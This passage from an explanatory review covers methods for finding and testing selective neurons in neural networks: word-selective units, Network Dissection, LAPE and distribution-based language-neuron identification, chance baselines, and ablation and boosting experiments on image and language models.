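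They then tested the model on 100 new strings, twelve visual puzzles and a task of choosing the picture that matches a typed sentence. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers. The table shows the changes relative to the intact model.

| Task | Word-selective units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Real or invented word | −32% | −21% |
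| Visual puzzles | No significant change | −21% |
| Matching a sentence to a picture | +10% | −13% |

Removing random units also damaged reading considerably, so the evidence for selectivity comes from the other two tasks. The rule for choosing how many units to remove guaranteed poor reading on the first 400 strings but did not ensure good performance on the puzzles, so the contrast is persuasive. However, twelve puzzles are a small sample, and some of the reading errors were blank or garbled answers, which suggest that the model had trouble answering rather than reading. Honarmand and colleagues also report reading deficits in two other models, Molmo-72B and Pixtral-12B, without significant effects on the puzzles.

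The units' location affects what they should be called. When the team instead removed top-ranked units from the image encoder, or from the component that connects it to the language model, the puzzles suffered more than reading did. Only removing units from the language model's feed-forward blocks impaired reading selectively. By that point, the picture is a series of vectors in the same stream as the text. Deciding that "ablood" isn't a word also takes knowledge of English, and the ablation might have damaged that knowledge rather than the model's ability to see the letters. The sentence task shows that the model could still understand typed English, but it doesn't require judging whether an odd string is a word. Typing the same strings into the prompt would test this more directly.

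The altered model only partly resembled people with dyslexia. It did worse on items that depend on sound, such as "beaf", which sounds like "beef", but showed no significant change on items that depend on letter order, such as "golve". People with dyslexia did worse on both. The human data come from a 2023 study by Luke and colleagues, whose title says that dyslexics have "an orthographic, not a phonological deficit" in this task, the opposite of the model's pattern.

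The most selective units predicted activity in the human word form area better than random units did, but only in sets of up to about 1.25 per cent of all units. The team removed a set more than five times as large, so the resemblance to the brain doesn't extend to most of the units responsible for the deficit.

### Words or strokes

Whether a unit counts as word-selective depends on what researchers compare words with. Agrawal and Dehaene compared text on a plain background with pictures of faces, houses, bodies and tools. A unit that responds to thin, dark strokes on white could pass that test without having anything to do with reading. Some evidently did, since networks trained without any words still had about four units that passed. Each kind of single-language network also had between three and ten units selective for an unfamiliar script but not for the one it was trained on.

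The unfamiliar scripts are a much better comparison, because they are also made of strokes on a plain background. They excited far fewer units than the learned script did, so most of the units that appeared with literacy respond to shapes common in the learned script rather than to strokes in general. Those shapes may also occur outside writing. Agrawal and Dehaene concede that a unit for the letter O may well respond to a ball. *Unveiling the origin of the word-specific area with the object space model*, a conference abstract, reports that networks trained only on objects can already tell words apart to a considerable degree, which suggests that reading needs fewer new features than one might think.

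The experiment on Qwen2-VL included scrambled words, which should control for strokes more directly, but Honarmand and colleagues describe a ranking that compares words with scrambled words, faces and objects combined. Suppose a unit has an average response of 10 to words, 9 to scrambled words and 0 to faces and objects. With equal numbers of each, its average response to the comparison images is 3, which is 7 lower than its response to words. The unit could therefore rank highly even though it barely distinguishes words from scrambled words. Comparing words with scrambled words alone would exclude it.

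Letter order gives stronger evidence that a unit responds to more than strokes. The strings "oxxx" and "xxox" contain the same strokes, so a unit that responds to only one of them must be sensitive to something else. It still isn't responding to a word, since both strings are nonsense. Most "word-selective" units in the French networks are better described as responding to a few letters at a certain position, and identifying a word takes many of them. Among the units described here, CLIP's multimodal neurons come closest to responding to a word as such, because they respond to both a written name and pictures of its subject.

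Vision-language models that read printed text very well may still depend heavily on the usual shapes of letters. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) altered text in two scripts while keeping it legible to people, and the tested models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. This result concerns the models' answers, so it can't show where the failure begins. Recording word-selective units while a model views the altered text would show whether the units stop responding or a later stage fails to use their responses.

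## Screening every unit against labelled data

The tests for word-selective units compared words with only a few other kinds of image. Researchers can broaden the comparison by collecting many labelled examples, scoring every unit in a network against every label, and keeping the units that match best. They can then use the scores to count matching units and compare networks. But a unit can only receive a label that is in the collection, and some unit will rank first for a label even if none matches it well.

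### Matching units to labelled regions of images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) screened every unit in image networks against labelled images. It merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark individual pixels.

For each unit, a program finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions in the whole collection. It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that threshold. If the unit detects cats, the marked region *M* should match the region *L* that carries the label "cat". The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

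IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|,

where |*M* ∩ *L*| is the number of pixels in both regions, |*M* ∪ *L*| is the number in at least one of them, and both sums run over the images. Here is an invented example with three images of 100 pixels each:

| Image | Pixels labelled "cat" | Pixels marked for the unit | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat the unit finds | 20 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
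| Cat the unit misses | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Dog | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 22 | 8 | 64 |

The IoU is 8/64 = 0.125. Both the missed cat and the false alarm on the dog lower it.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and give it the label with the highest score. That cut-off is lenient for some concepts. Suppose that cats cover 2 per cent of all pixels and the unit's marked regions cover 0.5 per cent. The unit reaches an IoU of 0.04 when just 19 per cent of its marked pixels are on cats. That is well above the 0.004 or so that a random 0.5 per cent of pixels would score, but four fifths of the unit's strongest activations could still be on something else. For large concepts, the same cut-off is too strict. If sky covers 15 per cent of all pixels, a unit that fires strongly only on sky can score at most 0.5/15 = 0.033, so it can't count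 as a sky detector.

The number of detectors therefore depends on the cut-off, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. They found that changing the cut-off left the ranking of networks stable, and ranking networks was their main purpose. A label from this method is much weaker evidence about whether a particular unit responds to only one thing.

They also asked people to check the program's labels for AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 image patches that strongly excited each unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For some units, raters had already accepted a description written by a person. Of these units, they accepted the program's label for 37 per cent in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth. When raters judged the human descriptions a second time, they accepted 82 per cent in the first layer and 91 per cent in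 the fifth.

### Concepts missing from the labels

The program did worst in the first layer because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units respond to. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit whose concept is missing from Broden won't score well. The problem is worse if the unit receives another label that happens to score slightly better than the rest.

Researchers sorted the early neurons of InceptionV1 into families by hand. In layer mixed3b, which contains the curve neurons from the drawing experiments, they found that many neurons that seemed to detect curves, boundaries or eyes weakly matched some other concept, often an object that a network is unlikely to recognise so early. For example, neuron 372 matched "cat" best, but it appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

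Labelling a whisker neuron "cat" is the same kind of mistake as calling a curve neuron a clock detector. The guess is reasonable because whiskers are usually on cats, but a larger collection of photographs would not correct it. Adding a label for curves would help only partly, because Broden also merges labels that differ in position, such as "left" and "right". The ten curve neurons would probably all get the same label, although each is distinguished mainly by the angle it prefers.

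Missing labels also make it hard to say how many concepts a layer represents. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768, the layer matched more distinct concepts. Increasing the number to 1,024 and then 2,048 added few more. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it recognise scenes. But the extra units might also respond to things that Broden doesn't label.

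### Whether single units match better than mixtures

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues claimed that single units in image networks are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, we would learn little about a unit from its match with "cat", because almost any direction in the layer would match something. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of the old ones. The network could classify images just as well after the rotation, because the next layer could undo it, but the rotated coordinates matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts.

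The number fell gradually as the rotation increased. This is strong evidence that training aligned concepts with single units in this layer, and a later paper on the same method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reaches the same conclusion. The fifth that remained after the full rotation is a useful estimate of how many labels the method would assign even if single units had no special status.

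Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such difference in BERT, but the coordinates they studied weren't neurons in a feed-forward block. Their annotators could also name any pattern they noticed, including ones that weren't really there, which a program with a fixed list of labels and a fixed cut-off can't do.

### Scoring neurons by language

Labelling text by language is much easier than labelling pixels, because whole documents are usually in one language. For their method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), Tang and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 and another model, BLOOM, on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. For each neuron, they measured the firing probability *p*ₖ, which is the proportion of tokens in language *k* on which the neuron fires. They then divided each firing probability by the neuron's total over all languages, so that the results add up to 1:

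*q*ₖ = *p*ₖ / Σ *p*ⱼ.

The score is the entropy of these proportions:

LAPE = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ.

Entropy ranges from zero, when a neuron fires for only one language, to a maximum when it fires equally often for all of them. For four languages, that maximum is ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The table shows four invented neurons.

| Neuron | English | Hindi | Chinese | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.435 |
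| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.385 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 0.435 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.839 |

Neuron A's firing probabilities add up to 0.60, so its proportions are 0.033 for each of the first three languages and 0.9 for Japanese. Its entropy is 3 × 0.033 × 3.40 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.435. Neuron B fires about equally often for every language, so its entropy is almost the maximum.

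Neuron C has the same score as neuron A, because dividing by the total removes differences in how often they fire overall. But neuron C fires on fewer than three in a thousand Japanese tokens. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues also require a minimum firing probability for at least one language. They set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all the firing probabilities in the model, which was 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so neuron A just passes. They then keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores.

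Neuron D clearly distinguishes Chinese and Japanese from the other two languages, but its score is nearly twice that of neuron A, and it fires too rarely to pass the minimum. Doubling all its firing probabilities would lift it above the minimum and leave the score at 0.839, so its selection would depend on how many other neurons score lower. LAPE can therefore miss neurons that two languages share, though it doesn't miss all of them. Tang and colleagues assigned about 23,000 neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 to seven languages, and their counts for the individual languages add up to 34,527, so the average "language-specific" neuron belongs to about one and a half languages.

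A minimum of 0.515 is high. A neuron that fired only on the German word "nicht" would respond to one recognisable thing and have zero entropy, but it would fail the test because it would fire on only a small percentage of German tokens. LAPE selects neurons that fire on most tokens of a text in some language, and these are more likely to carry a general signal about the language than to detect a particular word or letter.

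LAPE also ignores how strongly a neuron fires. The invented neuron described earlier had only German text in its top examples, but fired weakly on 100 times as many Dutch tokens. If its firing probabilities were 0.001 for German and 0.1 for Dutch, LAPE would label it almost purely Dutch, provided it fired often enough to qualify. The German and Dutch labels summarise different parts of the neuron's behaviour, so neither is obviously wrong. Network Dissection has the opposite bias, because it uses only the strongest 0.5 per cent of activations.

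### How many neurons each language gets

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models and tried cut-offs from 1 to 5 per cent. These are some of their counts for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Language | Script | Neurons at 1 per cent | Neurons at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 781 | 3,199 |
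| Chinese | Chinese | 681 | 2,286 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 638 | 2,286 |
| Maltese | Latin | 617 | 5,043 |
| Korean | Korean | 556 | 1,484 |
| Danish | Latin | 431 | 3,344 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 400 | 1,913 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 394 | 1,546 |
| French | Latin | 269 | 1,786 |
| English | Latin | 61 | 151 |

Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that languages in non-Latin scripts have notably more neurons. At the 1 per cent cut-off, the seven languages in other scripts average 706 neurons each and the 14 in Latin script average 367. But Arabic and Russian have fewer than several languages in Latin script, including Maltese and Danish. At 5 per cent, the averages are almost equal, at 2,629 for other scripts and 2,604 for Latin. Without Tibetan, the average for other scripts is lower than for Latin. The counts are therefore weak evidence about the effect of script, which researchers can test more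 directly by rewriting the same text in another script.

The change between cut-offs may come partly from how LAPE treats related languages. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons at the 1 per cent cut-off, about two thirds of each language's total. A neuron that fires equally often for Danish, Swedish and Norwegian can't score below ln 3 = 1.10, while one that fires only for Korean can score zero. So neurons that several languages share tend to enter the selection later, as the cut-off rises. This fits Danish, whose count grows almost eightfold between 1 and 5 per cent, and Korean, whose count grows less than threefold. It doesn't obviously explain Maltese, whose count also grows about eightfold although it has no such close relative among the other 20 languages.

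Counts also depend on which other languages are in the comparison. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a LAPE run on the same model with the same 1 per cent cut-off, but with only seven languages. With 21 languages instead of seven, French falls from 822 neurons to 269 and Spanish from 619 to 298, but Chinese falls only from 715 to 681. The larger set includes Italian and Portuguese, which probably share many neurons with French and Spanish, and the cut-off selects the same number of neurons for more languages. The two runs also used different text, so the comparison isn't exact, but a count such as 269 for French needs a list of the other languages.

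The counts do not measure how much of the model is devoted to each language. Tibetan has the most neurons in all four models and English the fewest, yet in a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 31.6 per cent of the Tibetan questions correctly, compared with 84.7 per cent of the English ones. Guessing would give 25 per cent. A neuron may fire on most Tibetan tokens because the text is unlike any of the model's other input, whether or not the model can process its meaning.

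Tang and colleagues also found far fewer neurons for English than for any other language in LLaMA-2. The largest model had 836 for English and about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the others. They speculated that the dominant language of the training text needs fewer specific neurons. Alternatively, LAPE may miss many of the neurons that distinguish English from other languages.

### Comparing whole distributions of activations

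The activation function in Llama models can produce small negative numbers, which LAPE counts as not firing. A neuron whose activation is negative on every English token and positive on every token in six other languages separates English from the rest perfectly. But its entropy is ln 6 = 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages, so LAPE rejects it.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaces the firing probability with the whole distribution of a neuron's activations in each language. For every pair of languages, it calculates the overlap between the two distributions:

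overlap = ∫ min(*p*(*v*), *p*′(*v*)) d*v*,

where *p*(*v*) and *p*′(*v*) are the probability densities of activation *v* in the two languages. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, sort a neuron's activations into low, medium and high. If the proportions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in English and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in French, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.

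The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a cut-off, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. For example, if a neuron's distributions for Chinese and Japanese are almost the same, but neither overlaps by more than 0.3 with any of five other languages, the method assigns the neuron to Chinese and Japanese together. LAPE has no such category and would penalise the neuron for being shared.

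In Llama-3.1-8B, where the cut-off was 0.40, the method selected 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of languages. The division was very uneven:

| Language | Single-language neurons | Neurons shared with other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 |
| English | 188 | 76 |
| French | 780 | 198 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 84 |

Of the 403 neurons for Chinese, 232 (57.6 per cent) are shared only with Japanese. LAPE had assigned 715 neurons to Chinese in the same model. The difference suggests that much of what LAPE attributes to Chinese is shared with Japanese, though neither count is the true number of Chinese neurons. Tang and colleagues had already seen an overlap between the two languages, and the newer method puts shared neurons in a separate category.

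The choice of languages also affects which neurons count as single-language. The label means that a neuron separates one language from the six others, and the same neuron might be assigned to a group of languages in a larger study. Indonesian has the most single-language neurons, 915, but no close relative among the seven languages. Some of those neurons might also respond to Malay, which was not included.

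The English result supports the suspicion that LAPE misses neurons. The new method found 188 single-language neurons for English, three times as many as LAPE, and about 70 per cent of them have a negative average activation on English text. Calling them English detectors may be misleading, since English tends to turn them off. But a later layer can use a low activation as a signal just as well as a high one, and replacing these neurons' activations with their averages for other languages affects the model's predictions on English.

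The list of a model's language neurons depends heavily on what is measured. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method assigned 2,972 to single languages, but only 989 neurons are in both sets. The sets' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, is 0.15. Three other measures of how well two distributions separate gave nearly the same set as the original measure of overlap, with Jaccard similarities of 0.92 to 0.99. Measures that also reward large differences in activation gave quite different sets, with similarities of 0.47 and 0.58.

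### Comparing the selection with chance

With seven languages, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which is 1 per cent of the about 458,700 neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks. This count doesn't measure how sharply the model distinguishes languages, because a rule that keeps the lowest 1 per cent will always return 4,587 neurons if enough of them pass the minimum firing probability. The same applies to the method that compares distributions, which sets its cut-off at a percentile of all the overlaps. Network Dissection fixes its cut-off at 0.04 in advance, so it could in principle find no detectors.

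Random sampling error is unlikely to explain the neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. With 100 million tokens per language, a neuron that fires equally often for every language would hardly ever seem to fire on 2 per cent of tokens in one and 54 per cent in another. The more serious concern is that a neuron may respond to something other than language that differs between the collections. If the Hindi articles discuss cricket more often than the others do, a cricket neuron could look like a Hindi neuron. One could estimate how often this happens by treating two English collections on different subjects as two languages and counting the neurons that fall below the original cut-off. Running the selection on translations of the same text would also help by keeping the subject the same.

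Studies that include a chance baseline have used it to test different things:

- Bau and colleagues rotated a layer at random and counted the matches again. This tests the selection itself, because it shows how many labels the same method and cut-off produce for arbitrary directions.
- Tang and colleagues switched off randomly chosen neurons to compare the effect with that of switching off the ones LAPE had selected. This tests whether the selected neurons matter to the model, but not how many neurons would pass by chance.
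- *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) looks for neurons associated with parts of speech and filters its candidates with a chi-squared test, which compares how often a neuron is active for each category with how often one would expect it to be if the category made no difference.
- *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) selects a fixed number of neurons for each label from audio and again from text, and tests whether the two sets overlap more than random sets of that size would.

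A chi-squared test can rule out sampling error, but with enough text it also detects trivial differences. Suppose a neuron fires on 50 per cent of 100,000 nouns and 51 per cent of 100,000 verbs. If the tokens are independent, the test statistic is 20, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The difference is still too small to call this a verb neuron. Testing every neuron in a large model also produces false positives. With 458,700 neurons and the usual threshold of 5 per cent, about 23,000 would pass even if none had any real preference.

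The overlap test is a better fit for methods that always return a fixed number of neurons. Two random sets of *k* neurons from a total of *N* share *k*²/*N* on average, so two random sets of 4,587 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would share about 46. If LAPE selected thousands of the same neurons from two unrelated collections of text, that would show that the selection doesn't just reflect the peculiarities of one collection.

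Despite their disagreement, LAPE and the newer method share 989 neurons. By the same calculation, random sets of the same sizes (4,587 and 2,972) would share about 30, so the overlap is some 33 times what chance would produce. The methods are clearly picking up something in common, but both lists come from the model's activations on Wikipedia text, so they could share the same mistakes. Both lists also concentrate in the later layers, and random sets drawn only from those layers would overlap more than sets drawn from the whole model.

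The audio study has a second test that avoids this last problem. It compares the overlap between audio and text neurons for the same label with the overlap for different labels, then recalculates the difference for every other possible pairing of the labels. Any tendency to select neurons from the same layers affects matching and mismatched pairs alike, so it can't produce a difference by itself. One could test languages the same way, by selecting neurons from encyclopedia articles and again from conversations, then checking whether the Hindi neurons from one source overlap more with the Hindi neurons from the other than with the Arabic ones. Four languages allow only 24 pairings, so even a perfect result would have a one in 24 chance of arising at random, but a study with more languages could give a much clearer answer.

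## Evidence from switching neurons off and on

Labelled data can show that a neuron fires mostly for one language or one kind of object, but the network may not use that signal. To test whether it does, researchers change the neuron's activation while the network runs and measure how the output changes. Fixing the activation at one value regardless of the input is called ablation.

### Choosing the new activation

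Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs. Boosting raises the activation, usually towards the value it has when the input contains what the neuron responds to.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 6 on German tokens and 2 on English ones. Zero ablation removes the German signal but also changes the activation on English text from 2 to 0. Mean ablation with the English average sets the activation to about 2 everywhere, which barely affects how the model processes English. On German text, though, later layers then receive the signal they normally get for English, so some of the damage may come from that false signal rather than from the loss of the German one.

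Neither zero ablation nor mean ablation always does less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in an image network. A likely reason is that a ReLU neuron's activation is often zero. If its activation is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compared several replacements in two language models. Mean ablation did slightly less damage than zero ablation, and setting each neuron to the peak of its distribution did the least. Replacing activations with random ones from other inputs did by far the most damage. Such a value is realistic for the neuron but doesn't fit the rest of the text, so later layers receive a combination of activations that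 would never normally occur. An ablation can therefore make a network fail even if the network didn't need any information from that neuron.

Removing many neurons usually does some harm whatever they respond to, so researchers also remove a random set of the same size for comparison. In the dyslexia experiment on Qwen2-VL, removing random units cut reading accuracy by 21 per cent. Ideally, the random neurons should also come from the same layers as the targeted ones and fire about as often. Zeroing a neuron that is already near zero on most tokens changes little, so comparison with a random set of rarely active neurons would make almost any set of frequently active ones look important.

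An ablation can also miss a neuron that the network uses, because other neurons compensate. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the input sum of a later neuron, which needs only 2 to fire. The later neuron still fires if either one is removed, but stops if both are. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such a pair in a small network that classifies digits. The network misclassified a large share of one digit class only when both neurons were removed.

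### Class-selective units in image networks

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ),

where *μ*ₘₐₓ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 4/8 = 0.5, and one that is active only for cats scores 1.

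Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero and measured the loss, or how badly the network predicts the labels. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss when it was removed was just 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. They concluded that methods which focus on highly selective units may be misleading.

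Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, got what looks like the opposite result. They studied VGG-16, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they set the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero one at a time and ranked them by how much this reduced accuracy on training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images. In tests on a single kind of scene, the network had to distinguish that kind from all the others, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

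| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four most important units for recognising ski resorts lowered accuracy on that class to 64.0 per cent. Those four units appear to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 per cent.

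These results are compatible because Morcos and colleagues measured the damage over all classes together. If a network with VGG-16's average accuracy lost one of its 365 classes completely, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 53.3/365 = 0.15 percentage points, so a unit can be vital to one class and hardly affect the total. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), some earlier ablations had improved accuracy on other classes, and the class that suffered wasn't always the one the unit was selective for.

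The studies also differed in which properties they looked at. Class selectivity is highest for a unit that responds to a single class, whereas the units in VGG-16 that best matched a labelled concept were those that mattered to many classes. Snow, for example, helps to identify other classes besides ski resorts. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not test selectivity for features.

Disagreement remains about what to conclude. Given the later results, the warning against studying selective units seems too broad, at least for object detectors. But Bau and colleagues chose their 20 units because removing them did damage, so some harm was to be expected. It is more surprising that so few units were enough, and that the network could still recognise ski resorts with little else. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared removing single units with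 removing random directions in the same layer, which doesn't depend on choosing units this way. The units were more specialised towards particular classes, but their advantage in overall accuracy was small, which fits both studies.

Bau and colleagues also switched on units in networks that generate pictures. These units act before the image is produced, so they help to draw objects rather than detect them. Turning off 20 "tree" units in a network that draws churches removed more than half of the tree area and revealed the parts of the buildings behind the trees. Turning on 20 "door" units added a door where a window had been, but did not add one on a tree or in the sky. The effect of turning on a unit therefore depends on activity in the rest of the network, which also matters for language neurons.

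### A German neuron and a French neuron

The clearest evidence that a single neuron can matter in a language model comes from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released for study. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) examined one of the smallest Pythia models, which has 70 million parameters. For every neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, all from the European Parliament. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns a threshold for that neuron's activation, and tested it on activations not used in training.

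The best neuron, number 669 in layer 3, had an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The probe distinguished only two languages, so the score doesn't show whether the neuron would also respond to Dutch.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the model used the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text. The model's loss on German text rose by more than 10 per cent. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the loss had been 3.0, for example, an increase of 10 per cent would raise the perplexity from 20 to 27, making the model as unsure as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens instead of 20. This is a large effect for one neuron out of about 12,000.

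The neuron affects predictions in two ways. Its output weights directly raise the probability of common German tokens. It also affects later neurons that respond to the start of a common German sequence and raise the probability of the rest, but only when the German neuron is active. To isolate the direct effect, the team ablated the neuron while holding all later layers at their original activations. Both effects were substantial. On 189 three-token sequences, the ablation more than doubled the loss. The team had chosen these sequences because the neuron mattered for predicting them, so the figure doesn't apply to German text in general.

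Neuron 669 detected German well long before the rest of the model came to depend on it for predicting German text. Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, and the neuron already had an F1 score of 0.9 by the 13th copy. Ablating it raised the loss on German by only 0.4 per cent at the 20th copy, but by more than 10 per cent by the 100th. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Ablating most of these one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss, and many of the neurons responded selectively to German only briefly.

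Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had found a French neuron in a similar way. They averaged each neuron's activation over whole passages of parliamentary text, then looked for the neuron that best distinguished French passages from those in other languages. Fixing the French neuron at zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French passages by 8 per cent on average and left other text nearly unaffected. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent for German, because the German study fixed its neuron at its average activation on English text instead of at zero.

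In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The larger model may still depend just as much on detecting French, because detection may be spread over many neurons, or other neurons may compensate when one is missing. Testing this would require ablating those neurons together.

It is also hard to say exactly what the French neuron detects, because it fires on French names in text that isn't French. The ablation shows that the neuron helps the small model predict French, but the result would be the same whether the neuron represented the language or something broader connected with France.

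### Switching off one language's neurons

Tang and colleagues zeroed the group of neurons that LAPE had assigned to a language, then measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text in every language. Their heatmaps show large increases mainly for the language whose neurons they had switched off, with much smaller effects on others. The pattern appeared in LLaMA-2, BLOOM and three other model families. When they removed growing numbers of French neurons, perplexity rose sharply on French, and Spanish was the only other language on which it rose much.

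The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 also answered questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The fourth column in the table gives the average of each language's five results when the neurons of one other language at a time were switched off.

| Language of the question | Intact model | Its own neurons off | Another language's neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
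| Chinese | 4.30 | 2.46 | 3.60 | 4.18 |
| French | 4.19 | 2.50 | 3.22 | 4.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.01 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 2.74 | 3.30 | 3.53 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 2.84 | 3.49 | 4.42 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 2.99 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were switched off, and switching off random neurons made almost no difference on average. This is good evidence that LAPE finds neurons that matter to the model's answers, but weaker evidence that they matter to one language only. Switching off a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.39 on average, and switching off another language's lowered it by 0.63, nearly half as much. Some of the overlap is between related languages. Without the Spanish neurons, the French score fell to 2.57, almost as low as without the French ones. But switching off the neurons for Indonesian, which isn't related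 to French, still lowered the French score by more than a point.

### Making a model answer in another language

If language neurons help to determine what language a model writes in, boosting them should change its output. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) selected 2,000 neurons for each of six languages. They scored each neuron by how well its average activation on a text identified the language, then took the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring. The lowest-scoring neurons also help to identify the language because their activations tend to be unusually low for it, as with the "English" neurons that English text turns off. They count almost four times as many neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 as Tang and colleagues do, so they must be including elements outside the hidden layers of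 the feed-forward blocks.

Researchers fixed all 2,000 of the target language's neurons at their median values for that language while the model wrote. Without a prompt, XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, had produced no German in 100 attempts. With the German neurons fixed, 95 per cent of its texts were in German. Fixing only the 1,000 best neurons gave 89 per cent, and fixing only the worst gave 31 per cent. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9.3 to 88.3 per cent. For LLaMA-2, which was trained mostly on English, it rose only from 14.5 to 35.7 per cent.

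Random disruption is unlikely to explain this, since the German neurons led to German output and the Japanese neurons to Japanese output. Each language's neurons therefore serve as a control for the others.

Kojima and colleagues then had the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 translate English sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Accuracy in each row below is the share of answers in the language whose neurons they held fixed.

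| Language named in the prompt | Neurons fixed | Accuracy before and after | BLEU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("a target language") | German | 0% → 66% | 2.6 → 17.7 |
| German | German | 96% → 99% | 32.8 → 24.4 |
| German | French | 0% → 3% | 2.6 → 3.1 |

When the prompt named no target language, fixing the activations of the German neurons made the model translate into German, often reasonably well. When the prompt asked for German, fixing another language's neurons had almost no effect. The exception was a prompt that asked for Japanese, where fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96 per cent of the time, perhaps because Chinese and Japanese share many neurons in this model. Fixing the German neurons when the prompt already asked for German made the translations worse, so these neurons must affect more than the choice of language.

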